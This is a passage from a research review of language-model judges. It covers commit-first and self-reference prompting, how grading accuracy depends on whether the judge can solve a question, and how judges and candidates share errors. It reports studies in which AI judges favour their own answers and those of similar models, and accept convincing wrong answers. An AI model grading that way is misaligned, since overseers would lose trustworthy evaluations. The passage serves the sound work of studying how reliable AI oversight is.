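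The 8B judge clearly improved. Zhou concludes that commit-first helps every judge except the smallest, but the 8B judge is the only one of these measured both with and without it. The 4B judge probably improved too, since its commit-first score of 0.308 is lower than the 8B judge's score under plain grading.

Even the larger judges still had an overstatement of more than 0.2 in nearly every version. Programs have no final answer to match, so the judge has to decide whether the candidate's program does the same job as its own solution, and a convincing program can still mislead it during that comparison.

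A prompt's wording can also matter more than the order of its steps. On the same 1,920 programs, a Llama judge understated quality by 0.11 under a strict instruction and overstated it by 0.72 under a lenient one. Developers who compare a plain judge with one that answers first therefore need to keep the rest of the prompt the same.

All the judges in Zhou's experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards. The near-zero false-positive rates all come from school arithmetic, where the judge can solve almost every problem and a program can match the answers exactly. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work, and suggests that a judge could commit to a grading rubric or a set of tests instead of a single answer.

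### Self-references on open-ended tasks

Developers have nevertheless used self-references for open-ended tasks since 2023. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the early tests, LLMBar. It contains 419 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the worse response often looks better, with a more polished tone or format.

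Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short list of grading rules and compared several prompts, including one with a self-reference.

| GPT-4's prompt, with rules | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on adversarial pairs | Average over all five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 95.5% | 80.8% | 83.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.5% | 76.6% | 80.2% |
| Self-reference | 95.5% | 82.6% | 85.2% |

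The self-reference improved the average by 1.5 points, or about six pairs out of 419. Adding the grading rules to the verdict-only prompt had already raised the average by more, from 77.2% to 83.7%.

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 a less accurate judge. According to Zeng and colleagues, its reasoning often favoured the superficially better response even more strongly. Writing about the responses gave GPT-4 more opportunity to praise the wrong one, whereas it wrote its own reference answer before seeing either response.

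The judge's own attempt can't serve as an answer key on open-ended tasks like these, but it may still help the judge notice what the instruction requires. That would explain a small gain here and a much larger one on arithmetic.

The judge in Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, is also instructed to answer first. Arena-Hard scores models by having the judge compare their responses to difficult user requests with those of a baseline model. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, includes the judge's prompt. The judge must first write its own answer, then compare both responses with it and correct any mistakes it finds. *JudgeBench* (2024), a separate test of AI judges, describes the five verdicts the judge then chooses from, which range from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

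The judge writes its answer with both responses already in the prompt. This is the looser procedure, under which GPT-4 still copied mistakes from the candidates on Zheng and colleagues' ten questions. A strict matching rule would be hard to apply anyway, because many of the requests ask for code.

The default judge prompt in version 2.0 still asks for the judge's own answer. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) compared it with one that dropped this request and told the judge to prioritise accuracy. GPT-4.1 judged the same two models' responses to 500 coding and maths prompts under both sets of instructions. The result (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 26.9% of the prompts.

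Most of those changes were noise. When Yorke reran the same default prompt, 21.2% of the results changed, and rerunning the accuracy-first version changed 19.3%. The new instructions therefore changed about 7 percentage points more of the results than a rerun would have. The overall score moved by half a point, which is also within the noise.

In a third version, GPT-4.1 had to give the verdict alone, with no answer or reasoning. This changed 41.6% of the results, mostly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Without working through the task, GPT-4.1 seems to have been worse at telling the responses apart, or at least more prone to declaring ties.

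These results don't establish whether asking the judge for its own answer makes Arena-Hard more accurate, because Yorke changed several instructions at once and had almost no correct answers to check the verdicts against. They do show that a developer needs to run each setup more than once before attributing a changed verdict to the new prompt.

On tasks with nothing to solve, answering first may waste effort. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) compared five prompts across 30 models. Most tasks involved classifying responses as harmful, illegal or damaging to a brand. With one prompt, the judge had to write its own response, compare it with the given one, and then check its own reasoning. They dropped this prompt after the first stage because it performed worse and less consistently than prompts with detailed criteria or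 worked examples, and produced longer output.

That result makes sense. If a user asks how to rob someone, the judge's own response will probably be a refusal. Another model's response can differ from that refusal and still be safe, so comparing the two doesn't settle whether the response is harmful. Clear criteria are more useful here than a reference.

### Judges that already reason before answering

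Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. Such a model may already solve the problem when it grades, so an instruction to do so may add little, though the evidence on this is indirect.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 200 LLMBar pairs, with and without an instruction to analyse the responses step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, scored 83.5% both times. Claude Sonnet 4, which reasons only when the developer turns that mode on, rose from 74% to 87%. The other three models gained 3 or 4 points each, too little to be statistically significant with 200 pairs. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also reasons by default.

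We'd expect this pattern if built-in reasoning makes the instruction redundant, but two or three models are too few to establish it. Soumik's judges could also declare a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar because every pair has a better response. On another benchmark, the same instruction cut Claude's ties from 24% of verdicts to 4%, so some of Claude's 13-point gain may come from choosing a response more often rather than from better analysis. Soumik also asked the judges for an analysis of the responses, not for their own solutions.

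Zhou's programming test addresses the question more directly because its judging budget of 12,288 tokens left plenty of room for reasoning. Commit-first still reduced the 8B judge's overstatement by 0.15. But it also gave the judge a separate budget of 24,576 tokens for its own solution, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of answering first from that of extra computation.

For a strong reasoning model, the matching rule is probably more valuable than the instruction to solve the problem first. The model may work out the right answer without being told to, but under a plain prompt it can still reason its way to accepting a different one. A test on current models would need to give the plain judge and the commit-first judge the same reasoning budget, then add the matching rule separately.

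## Grading accuracy on questions the judge can and cannot answer

A judge that compares answers with its own solution should grade well on questions it can solve and badly on the rest. An average over all questions can hide this difference, because gains on the questions the judge can solve may offset losses on the others. Researchers therefore test which questions the judge answers correctly, then measure its grading accuracy separately on those questions and on the ones it missed.

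### Finance questions with expert graders

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on questions that are hard to grade without specialist knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and reference solutions from scratch, spending about an hour on each. One question concerns a company that leases telephones for two years. It pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each year, a total of $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in the first accounting year, so the expense for that year is $7,875. A candidate answer of $3,000, the amount paid so far, would be wrong, but the mistake is easy to miss.

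The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, after correcting its reference answers, and collected answers to all 200 questions from six models. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, marking an answer wrong if it contained a single wrong step. After dropping the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict, the researchers had 1,036 answers for pointwise grading and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

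Five of the six models also served as judges. Each judge graded without a reference, with its own answer to the question as the reference, and with the human-written solution. The prompt described the reference as always correct, even when the judge had written it. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders depended heavily on whether it could answer the question:

| GPT-4o's reference, pairwise grading | Kappa on questions it answered correctly | Kappa on questions it answered wrongly |
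|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Self-reference | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Human-written reference | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With the self-reference, GPT-4o graded more accurately when its own answer was right and less accurately when it was wrong. The other judges showed much the same pattern on pairs. Self-references raised kappa for all five judges on questions they had answered correctly. On questions they had got wrong, kappa fell for four judges and stayed at −0.08, slightly worse than chance, for Microsoft's Phi-4.

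On a missed question, the self-reference is a wrong solution by definition, so a shared error steers the judge towards the wrong pick.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong references by editing errors into the human-written solutions. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' kappa was 0.21 with these wrong references, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a solution to an unrelated question.

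The judges usually reported a match that didn't exist when the reference was faulty, but GPT-4o sometimes detected the error and overruled the reference. Lee et al. (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that judges' scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with the answer the judge would otherwise have given. A reference the judge wrote itself seldom creates such a conflict, so the judge is probably less likely to overrule a mistake in it than one in a reference from another source.

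### When a wrong reference raises agreement

The results for pointwise grading are less consistent. On questions the judge had answered incorrectly, self-references raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.23 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Kappa fell slightly for the other three judges. The margins of error overlap, but both increases were about the same size when the researchers reworded the prompt, so the original wording probably didn't cause them.

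A wrong reference can improve grading accuracy by making a lenient judge stricter. In pointwise grading, if the judge could not answer a question correctly, most of the candidates probably could not either, so most of their answers should be rejected. In pairwise grading, by contrast, one of the two answers is always right.

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers to questions it can't solve, and only 20 of the answers are correct. Without a reference, it accepts 19 of the correct answers and 48 of the 80 wrong ones, which gives a kappa of 0.19. With its own faulty solution as a reference, it accepts 10 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and kappa rises to 0.21. Yet the judge has become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because its acceptance rates for the two are now 25 percentage points apart instead of 35.

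The same effect may explain why self-references did better over all questions than the separate results would lead us to expect:

| Judge, pointwise grading of all questions | Kappa with no reference | Kappa with a self-reference | Kappa with a human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
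| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Phi-4's kappa barely changed on either the questions it had answered correctly (0.48 to 0.47) or those it had missed (0.03 to 0.02), but it rose by 0.20 across all questions. This is probably because Phi-4 became stricter on the questions it had missed, where most answers were wrong. Being stricter there improves overall agreement even if Phi-4 is no better at identifying the few correct answers.

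Whether this is an improvement depends on the measure. Phi-4's F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 with a self-reference. F1 is a kind of average of a judge's precision and the share of correct answers it accepts, so it gives no direct credit for rejecting wrong answers. A developer who cares more about keeping out wrong answers than about losing correct ones would probably still prefer the stricter Phi-4.

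### Self-preference and the human reference

Judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models under every kind of reference, and the difference was especially large when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that self-written references make this self-preference worse than having no reference, which is hard to avoid if the reference and the answer are the same text.

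Human-written references reduced both the judges' errors and their self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier study of free-form question answering, found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. Models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade other answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, the human reference helped every judge in both grading formats, whether or not the judge could answer the question. The small Qwen model with a human reference agreed with the graders more closely (0.63) than GPT-4o did without one (0.47).

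Part of this advantage comes from the experiment's design. The human graders saw the same references and were told to grade only against them, even if they found an error. A judge with the human reference therefore followed almost the same procedure as the human graders, whose grades set the standard. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) identifies another mechanical advantage. When a question has one acceptable answer, a correct candidate repeats the reference, so the judge can easily recognise it.

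### Lin and colleagues' weak correlations

Lin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that solving and judging are only weakly related. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks: 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, three sets of school arithmetic problems, and four sets of conversations with human preference labels. Each task had 100 questions with answers from three other models, and the judges graded one answer at a time.

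On MMLU-Pro, their judges' F1 scores were between 0.86 and 0.91 on questions the judges had solved and between 0.33 and 0.55 on questions they had missed. This gap appears to agree with the finance study, but it is confounded by whether the candidate's answer is right. The questions a judge can solve tend to be easier, so more of the candidate answers to them are correct, and most judges are better at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones.

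A judge that never uses its own knowledge could therefore still score higher on the questions it can solve. Suppose it accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones on every kind of question. If 80% of the candidate answers are correct on questions it can solve, and 30% on questions it can't, its verdicts will be right 86% of the time on the solvable questions and 63.5% on the others, with F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.61.

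A partial correlation removes this effect. In plain terms, it measures whether a judge grades better on questions it can solve when we compare right answers only with right answers, and wrong answers only with wrong ones. Lin and colleagues recorded three yes-or-no facts for each item: whether the judge solved the question (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the candidate's answer was right (A). They calculated the ordinary correlation r between each two of these, then combined them:

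r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

The subtraction removes the part of the link between solving and judging that comes from the candidate's correctness. The denominator rescales the remainder to between −1 and 1. The result is exactly 0 for the judge that does not use its own knowledge.

Across 11 judges and three question sets (MMLU-Pro, the arithmetic set GSM8K and the writing questions from MT-Bench), 25 of the 33 partial correlations were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. The GSM8K correlations are the least informative because some judges got only a few questions wrong.

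Leniency probably explains much of the weakness. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers the judges called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the true share. A judge that accepts most answers will be right about the correct ones whether or not it can solve the question, and will accept many wrong ones even when it can solve it.

On MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had solved and the candidate had missed, the judges' F1 was only 0.46 to 0.75. Since every answer in this group is wrong, F1 presumably measures how well the judges detected wrong answers, which would mean they rejected only about 30% to 60% of them.

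This solve-to-judge gap appeared even though the judges' step-by-step prompt was a recompute prompt.

### What self-references change

Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 were above 0.5. On the MMLU-Pro questions that the judge had solved and the candidate had missed, F1 rose to between 0.78 and 0.97. Interpreted the same way as before, these scores mean the judges caught about 64% to 94% of the wrong answers. A judge's grading got worse where its own answer was wrong.

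The gain outweighed the loss only if the judge solved enough of the questions correctly. On MMLU-Pro, self-references beat the step-by-step prompt only for judges that solved more than about 50% of them. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets, and 11 judges are too few to locate it precisely.

The figure is plausible for questions with many options. Kim and colleagues found an average q of 0.42 on a test with mostly ten options. With that value, the earlier break-even formula gives a threshold of 51% against the plain judge that is right 68% of the time. The close match is partly luck, because the plain judge was hypothetical and a more lenient one would be easier to beat. Lin and colleagues measured performance by F1, so a threshold based on accuracy could be different.

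The correlation rises partly because a judge that grades by its own answer gives verdicts that depend on that answer, whether or not its grading has improved. For example, the earlier hypothetical blind solver, with a solve accuracy of 30% and q = 0.3, would have a partial correlation of 0.62 even though it was less accurate than a judge that rejects every answer.

The mechanical part is probably largest on the MT-Bench writing questions, where the average rise was 0.52, compared with 0.26 on GSM8K and 0.29 on MMLU-Pro. These questions asked which of two pieces of writing people had preferred. The candidate answer was another model's pick and the self-reference was the judge's own, so the judge had little to do except check whether the two matched. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.93.

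A higher correlation still helps a developer choose a judge. Lin and colleagues recommend choosing by solve accuracy when the judge will grade with self-references, and their data support this. With a step-by-step prompt, a model that solves problems well may still grade poorly.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a weak correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes can go with a large difference in accuracy. Suppose a judge solves 60% of the questions and, with the candidate's correctness held fixed, gives the right verdict on 88% of those and 65% of the rest. Most developers would care about that 23-point difference, but the correlation is only 0.28, near the top of the range that Lin and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro.

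The confounding that Lin and colleagues identified also can't explain GPT-4o's pairwise results in the finance study. Every pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, so the mix is the same whether or not GPT-4o could answer the question. Without a reference, its kappa still fell from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on questions it couldn't.

The mix of answers can distort the pointwise results, however. With a human reference, GPT-4o's pointwise kappa was 0.81 on questions it had missed and 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly. GPT-4o is unlikely to actually be better at grading questions it can't answer.

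Self-preference may have widened the pairwise gap, because the judges were also candidates. When a pair included the judge's own answer, a judge that always favoured itself would be right on questions it had solved and wrong on those it had missed. Lin and colleagues avoided this by using different models as candidates and judges, which may be one reason they found a weaker link.

Earlier evidence was mixed in a similar way. *JudgeBench* contains 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair. Its creators kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in some attempts and wrongly in others. They then compared how often four models could solve the questions with how often they picked the right answer:

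| Model | Questions solved | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The totals are very close, but they don't show that a model misjudges the same questions it fails to solve. The gap between solving and judging accuracy also varies widely by subject. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 59% of the maths problems and judged 75% of the maths pairs correctly.

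The two columns also have different baselines. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory picks counted as wrong, so a judge that picked at random each time would score 25%. A solver that guessed on a ten-option question would score 10%.

A second experiment changed which model's answers the judges compared. Claude's accuracy fell from 64% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers to 45% on pairs that *JudgeBench* built from Claude's own answers. Those pairs come from questions that Claude sometimes gets wrong, so the drop fits the idea that judges grade poorly on questions they can't reliably solve. But GPT-4o scored slightly higher on its own pairs (57%) than on Claude's (54%). These scores are out of date, since o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, had already reached 81% on the original GPT-4o pairs.

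How accurately a judge grades maths depends greatly on the answers it is given. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two answers to a maths problem and asked whether both, neither or only one was right. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, classified 90% of the pairs correctly on GSM8K but only 61% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The four best judges recognised two correct answers more than 95% of the time, and they did worst when both answers were wrong.

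Stephan and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each judge. They found that the solving scores of the judge and the two candidates together explained 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy. This is weaker evidence that good solvers make good judges than it may seem, because a judge's own solving score could take only three values in its model, one for each dataset. Most of the explained variation probably comes from the candidates and the difficulty of the datasets.

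The judges also favoured strong candidates even when those candidates were wrong. If only the weaker candidate had the right answer, judges often chose it less than 20% of the time. Having the judge solve the problem itself and then taking the most common of the three answers was, on average, at least as accurate as letting the judge choose between the two candidates.

### Generous grading without a reference

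Many judges accept answers they should reject, so testing what a judge knows is not enough to predict how it will grade. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) therefore first tested how much each judge knew about the task, then measured how its verdicts changed depending on whether and where the prompt included a reference answer.

In experiments covering three languages, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though typically fewer, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments on the subset that people had graded. Kranti and Vajjala recommend comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before relying on it without references.

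Smaller judges have the same weakness on a scientific benchmark. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) covers 4,530 answers, 20% of them correct, to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Qwen3-14B gave the right verdict 88% of the time when it had the answer key. Without the key, neither Qwen3-14B nor an 8-billion-parameter judge could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones.

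Even with the answer key, Qwen3-14B accepted 10% of the wrong answers. Because wrong answers were so common, it estimated the models' overall accuracy at 25% instead of 20%. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the leniency. Jain and colleagues saw a similar bias when judges checked feedback on student programs.

### Hard to solve or hard to grade

A question that a judge answers incorrectly may be hard to grade for reasons other than the judge's lack of knowledge. It may be ambiguous, need a long answer or tend to produce convincing wrong answers. Comparing grading accuracy on questions the judge answers correctly and incorrectly can't separate these causes from lack of knowledge.

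Judges tend to fail on the same items. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), most of the other judges rejected a right answer in 61% to 88% of cases when one judge rejected it, compared with 16% to 36% when that judge accepted it. Sorting questions by one judge's failures would therefore partly sort them by whatever makes judges in general fail, which could be something about the questions or facts that none of the judges know.

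The human references in the finance study provide a partial check on whether judges grade missed questions poorly because they lack the answer or because those questions are harder to grade. In pairwise grading, the human reference cut the difference in kappa between answered and missed questions from 0.48 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.01 for Llama 3.3. A correct solution would not help this much if the missed questions were simply hard to grade, so most of the difficulty for these two judges came from not having the answer.

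The weaker judges had some trouble even when given the answer. The difference shrank to 0.16 for Phi-4 and 0.15 for Qwen 2.5, but stayed at about 0.2 for Yi 1.5.

Other experiments kept the questions the same and changed the information available to the judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gave judges retrieved evidence on four sets of factual questions. Grading accuracy rose for every combination of judge, candidate and dataset, by as much as 44 points on PopQA.

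*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. Giving the judge relevant knowledge raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852, and giving it a reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Differences between questions can't explain these gains, so missing knowledge causes some bad verdicts. But retrieved evidence may contain the answer, and solving a maths problem takes more than knowing facts. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about whether a better solver would be a better judge of mathematics.

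Sorting questions by whether the judge can solve them is also imprecise. Both main studies relied on a single answer per question from the judge, but a model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, as the selection of questions for JudgeBench shows. Some questions will therefore be in the wrong group. When the judge has no reference, this makes the effect of solving ability look smaller than it is.

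This problem largely disappears with a self-reference, because the label describes the exact solution in the judge's prompt. Some of the extra difference with self-references may therefore come from more accurate labels.

A better comparison would have several judges grade the same answers. For each question, researchers could compare the judges that solved it with those that didn't, after allowing for each judge's overall accuracy. Question difficulty would then be the same for both groups. Krumdick and colleagues' five judges all graded the same answers, so their data would allow a small version of this test, but neither they nor Lin and colleagues report one.

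## How often judges and candidates make the same mistake

Judges with the same solve accuracy can grade very differently when they use their own answers as references. Suppose a candidate answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and a judge solves 80 of the same 100. The result depends on where the judge's 20 failures fall:

| The judge's 20 failures | Correct verdicts | Score the judge gives the candidate |
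|---|---|---|
| On questions the candidate got right | 80% | 40 |
| On questions the candidate missed, with the same wrong answers | 80% | 80 |
| On questions the candidate missed, with different wrong answers | 100% | 60 |

The judge rejects 20 good answers in the top row and approves 20 bad ones in the middle row. To predict which of the three cases is closest, a developer needs to know how often the judge and candidate fail on the same questions and, when they do, how often their wrong answers match (q in the earlier formula).

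### Chance baselines for matching errors

Kim and colleagues measured an average q of 60% on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Random picks among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%, and nearly all pairs of models were above these baselines. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

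Models that err independently still choose the same wrong option more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 80% of the models that miss it choose one of them while the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models that both miss the question independently will then match 66% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked among the wrong options at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this by estimating the chance of a match for each question from the wrong answers that other models gave.

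The unadjusted rate matters for predicting false positives, because a judge that picks the same tempting wrong option as the candidate will accept the candidate's answer, whatever the reason for the match. The adjusted rate is more useful for deciding whether a different judge would help.

A reference based on a majority vote can also be wrong when a question has a tempting wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

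More accurate models tend to share more of their errors. On the leaderboard with the 60% average, a regression by Kim and colleagues predicts a rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On the other leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7, and a shared architecture adds 8.

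A better solver can still be a better judge, but by less than its solve accuracy suggests. If a judge solves half of the questions the candidate missed and q is 0.4, it accepts 20% of the wrong answers. If a stronger judge solves 80% of them but q rises to 0.7, it accepts 14%. If q had stayed at 0.4, it would have accepted 8%.

### Judges favour models that resemble them

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

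CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over questions. It accounts for each model's confidence, so two models almost evenly split between the same two options count as similar even if their top choices differ. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the observed pair would agree if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options.

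For two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, while an older measure, error consistency, counts them as agreement. This makes CAPA more relevant to judges that grade by matching answers.

CAPA still does not measure q, because it also rises when two models solve the same questions. Two models that solve the same 70% of questions and pick wrong options at random on the rest would score 0.58, even though their wrong answers match only by chance.

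Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference. They measured how similar each model was to each judge by calculating CAPA from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Every judge tended to pass more answers from models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation exists because accurate models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held fixed, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B but 67% from Llama 3.1 70B, which was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice questions.

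The judges in this experiment didn't have to write their own solutions, so they may have shared the candidates' errors or found a familiar style of reasoning convincing. The adjustment for accuracy is also imperfect, because it uses multiple-choice scores while the judges graded free text.

### Checking its own answers, its family's and other families'

Lu and colleagues tested judges on their own answers, on answers from other models in the same family (a series such as Qwen3 or Llama 3), and on answers from other families. The judges reasoned step by step about each answer before giving a verdict. Their verifier gain was smallest on their own answers and largest on those from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest reasoning families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

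Similarity between solutions seems to be part of the reason. Lu and colleagues turned each model's solutions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and measured how close the embeddings were. Judges accepted more wrong answers from candidates whose solutions resembled their own. This held even among 108 pairings of models from different families, where gains also fell as similarity rose.

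A strong reasoning model may also have done much of the checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, the mistakes left in its final answer are the ones it missed while solving, and the same model is less likely to find them on a second look.

Some of the difference in gain probably comes from the candidates' starting accuracy. If 90% of a strong model's answers are correct, filtering them can add at most 10 points, while the average over other families includes weaker candidates with more room to improve. Starting accuracy can't explain why strong solvers accept more wrong answers from themselves, although strong models' mistakes are also harder to spot.

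Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' average solve accuracy by 35% and made them more useful for judging other model families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid without being able to fill it in, but it usually has to know an obscure fact to check it.

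### Whether another family is enough

These results favour a judge from another family, but they don't show how many shared errors the switch removes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this with pairs of models that separately judged the same true-or-false claims. They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

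false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap we'd expect if the errors were independent, and the rest comes from correlation. Suppose each model accepts 21% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 10.4% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.7%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

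The correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families of models, using 15 open-weight models. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to separate true claims from false ones, to read each model's judgments from its internal activations. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but another kind of probe gave 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

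Tests that use true-or-false claims may understate the benefit of choosing a judge from another model family. Two models that wrongly accept a claim necessarily give the same answer, while two wrong solutions to a maths problem can end in different numbers. However, Zhou's plain judges still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers even when they came from a different developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors.

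The cause of these shared errors is less clear. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this trend. Hard questions make models fail together, but their mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Answer format also affects how often models fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, there were almost no questions that every model missed, but there were some when the models had to write their own answers. Lucky guesses presumably explain part of the difference. With free-response questions, a judge that grades by matching answers may therefore fail alongside the candidate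 more often but give the same wrong answer less often.

Shared training data is a plausible cause of judges and candidates making the same mistakes, since developers draw on much of the same text and sometimes train one model on another's output. Tieman and Markou suspect this but didn't test it. A direct test would change a model's training data without changing its ability, which is hard to do.

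They did find a way to choose models that share fewer errors. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much two models' responses had in common by compressing them together, after removing the effects of length and character frequencies. Models with less in common gave the same wrong answer less often on ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning. The correlation was modest, at −0.22. Five-model panels chosen for this diversity and decided by majority vote gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable panels.

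A developer who has some answer keys can count how often a judge accepts a candidate's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models this way. For developers without a key, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share an error. This check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

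### Shared verdicts on rubrics

Judges can also make the same mistakes without solving the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. In one test, HealthBench, the judges decided whether a chatbot's reply to a health question met a given criterion.

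Jev made 92 errors on HealthBench in one setup, and 55.8% of the language models' verdicts on those items repeated its mistake. If their errors were independent of Jev's, 27.5% would be expected to do so. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the 27.5% from how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and correct label.

The overlap was greater where Jev was most confident. On 84 confident errors from seven other sets of items, which mostly used graded scales, the language models repeated 96% of Jev's mistakes, compared with an expected 50%. Some of these may not be clear mistakes, because the human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that several people had rated. HealthBench is stronger evidence because physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident errors sampled there. The language models repeated Jev's verdict 32 times out of 36, compared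 with an expected 10.

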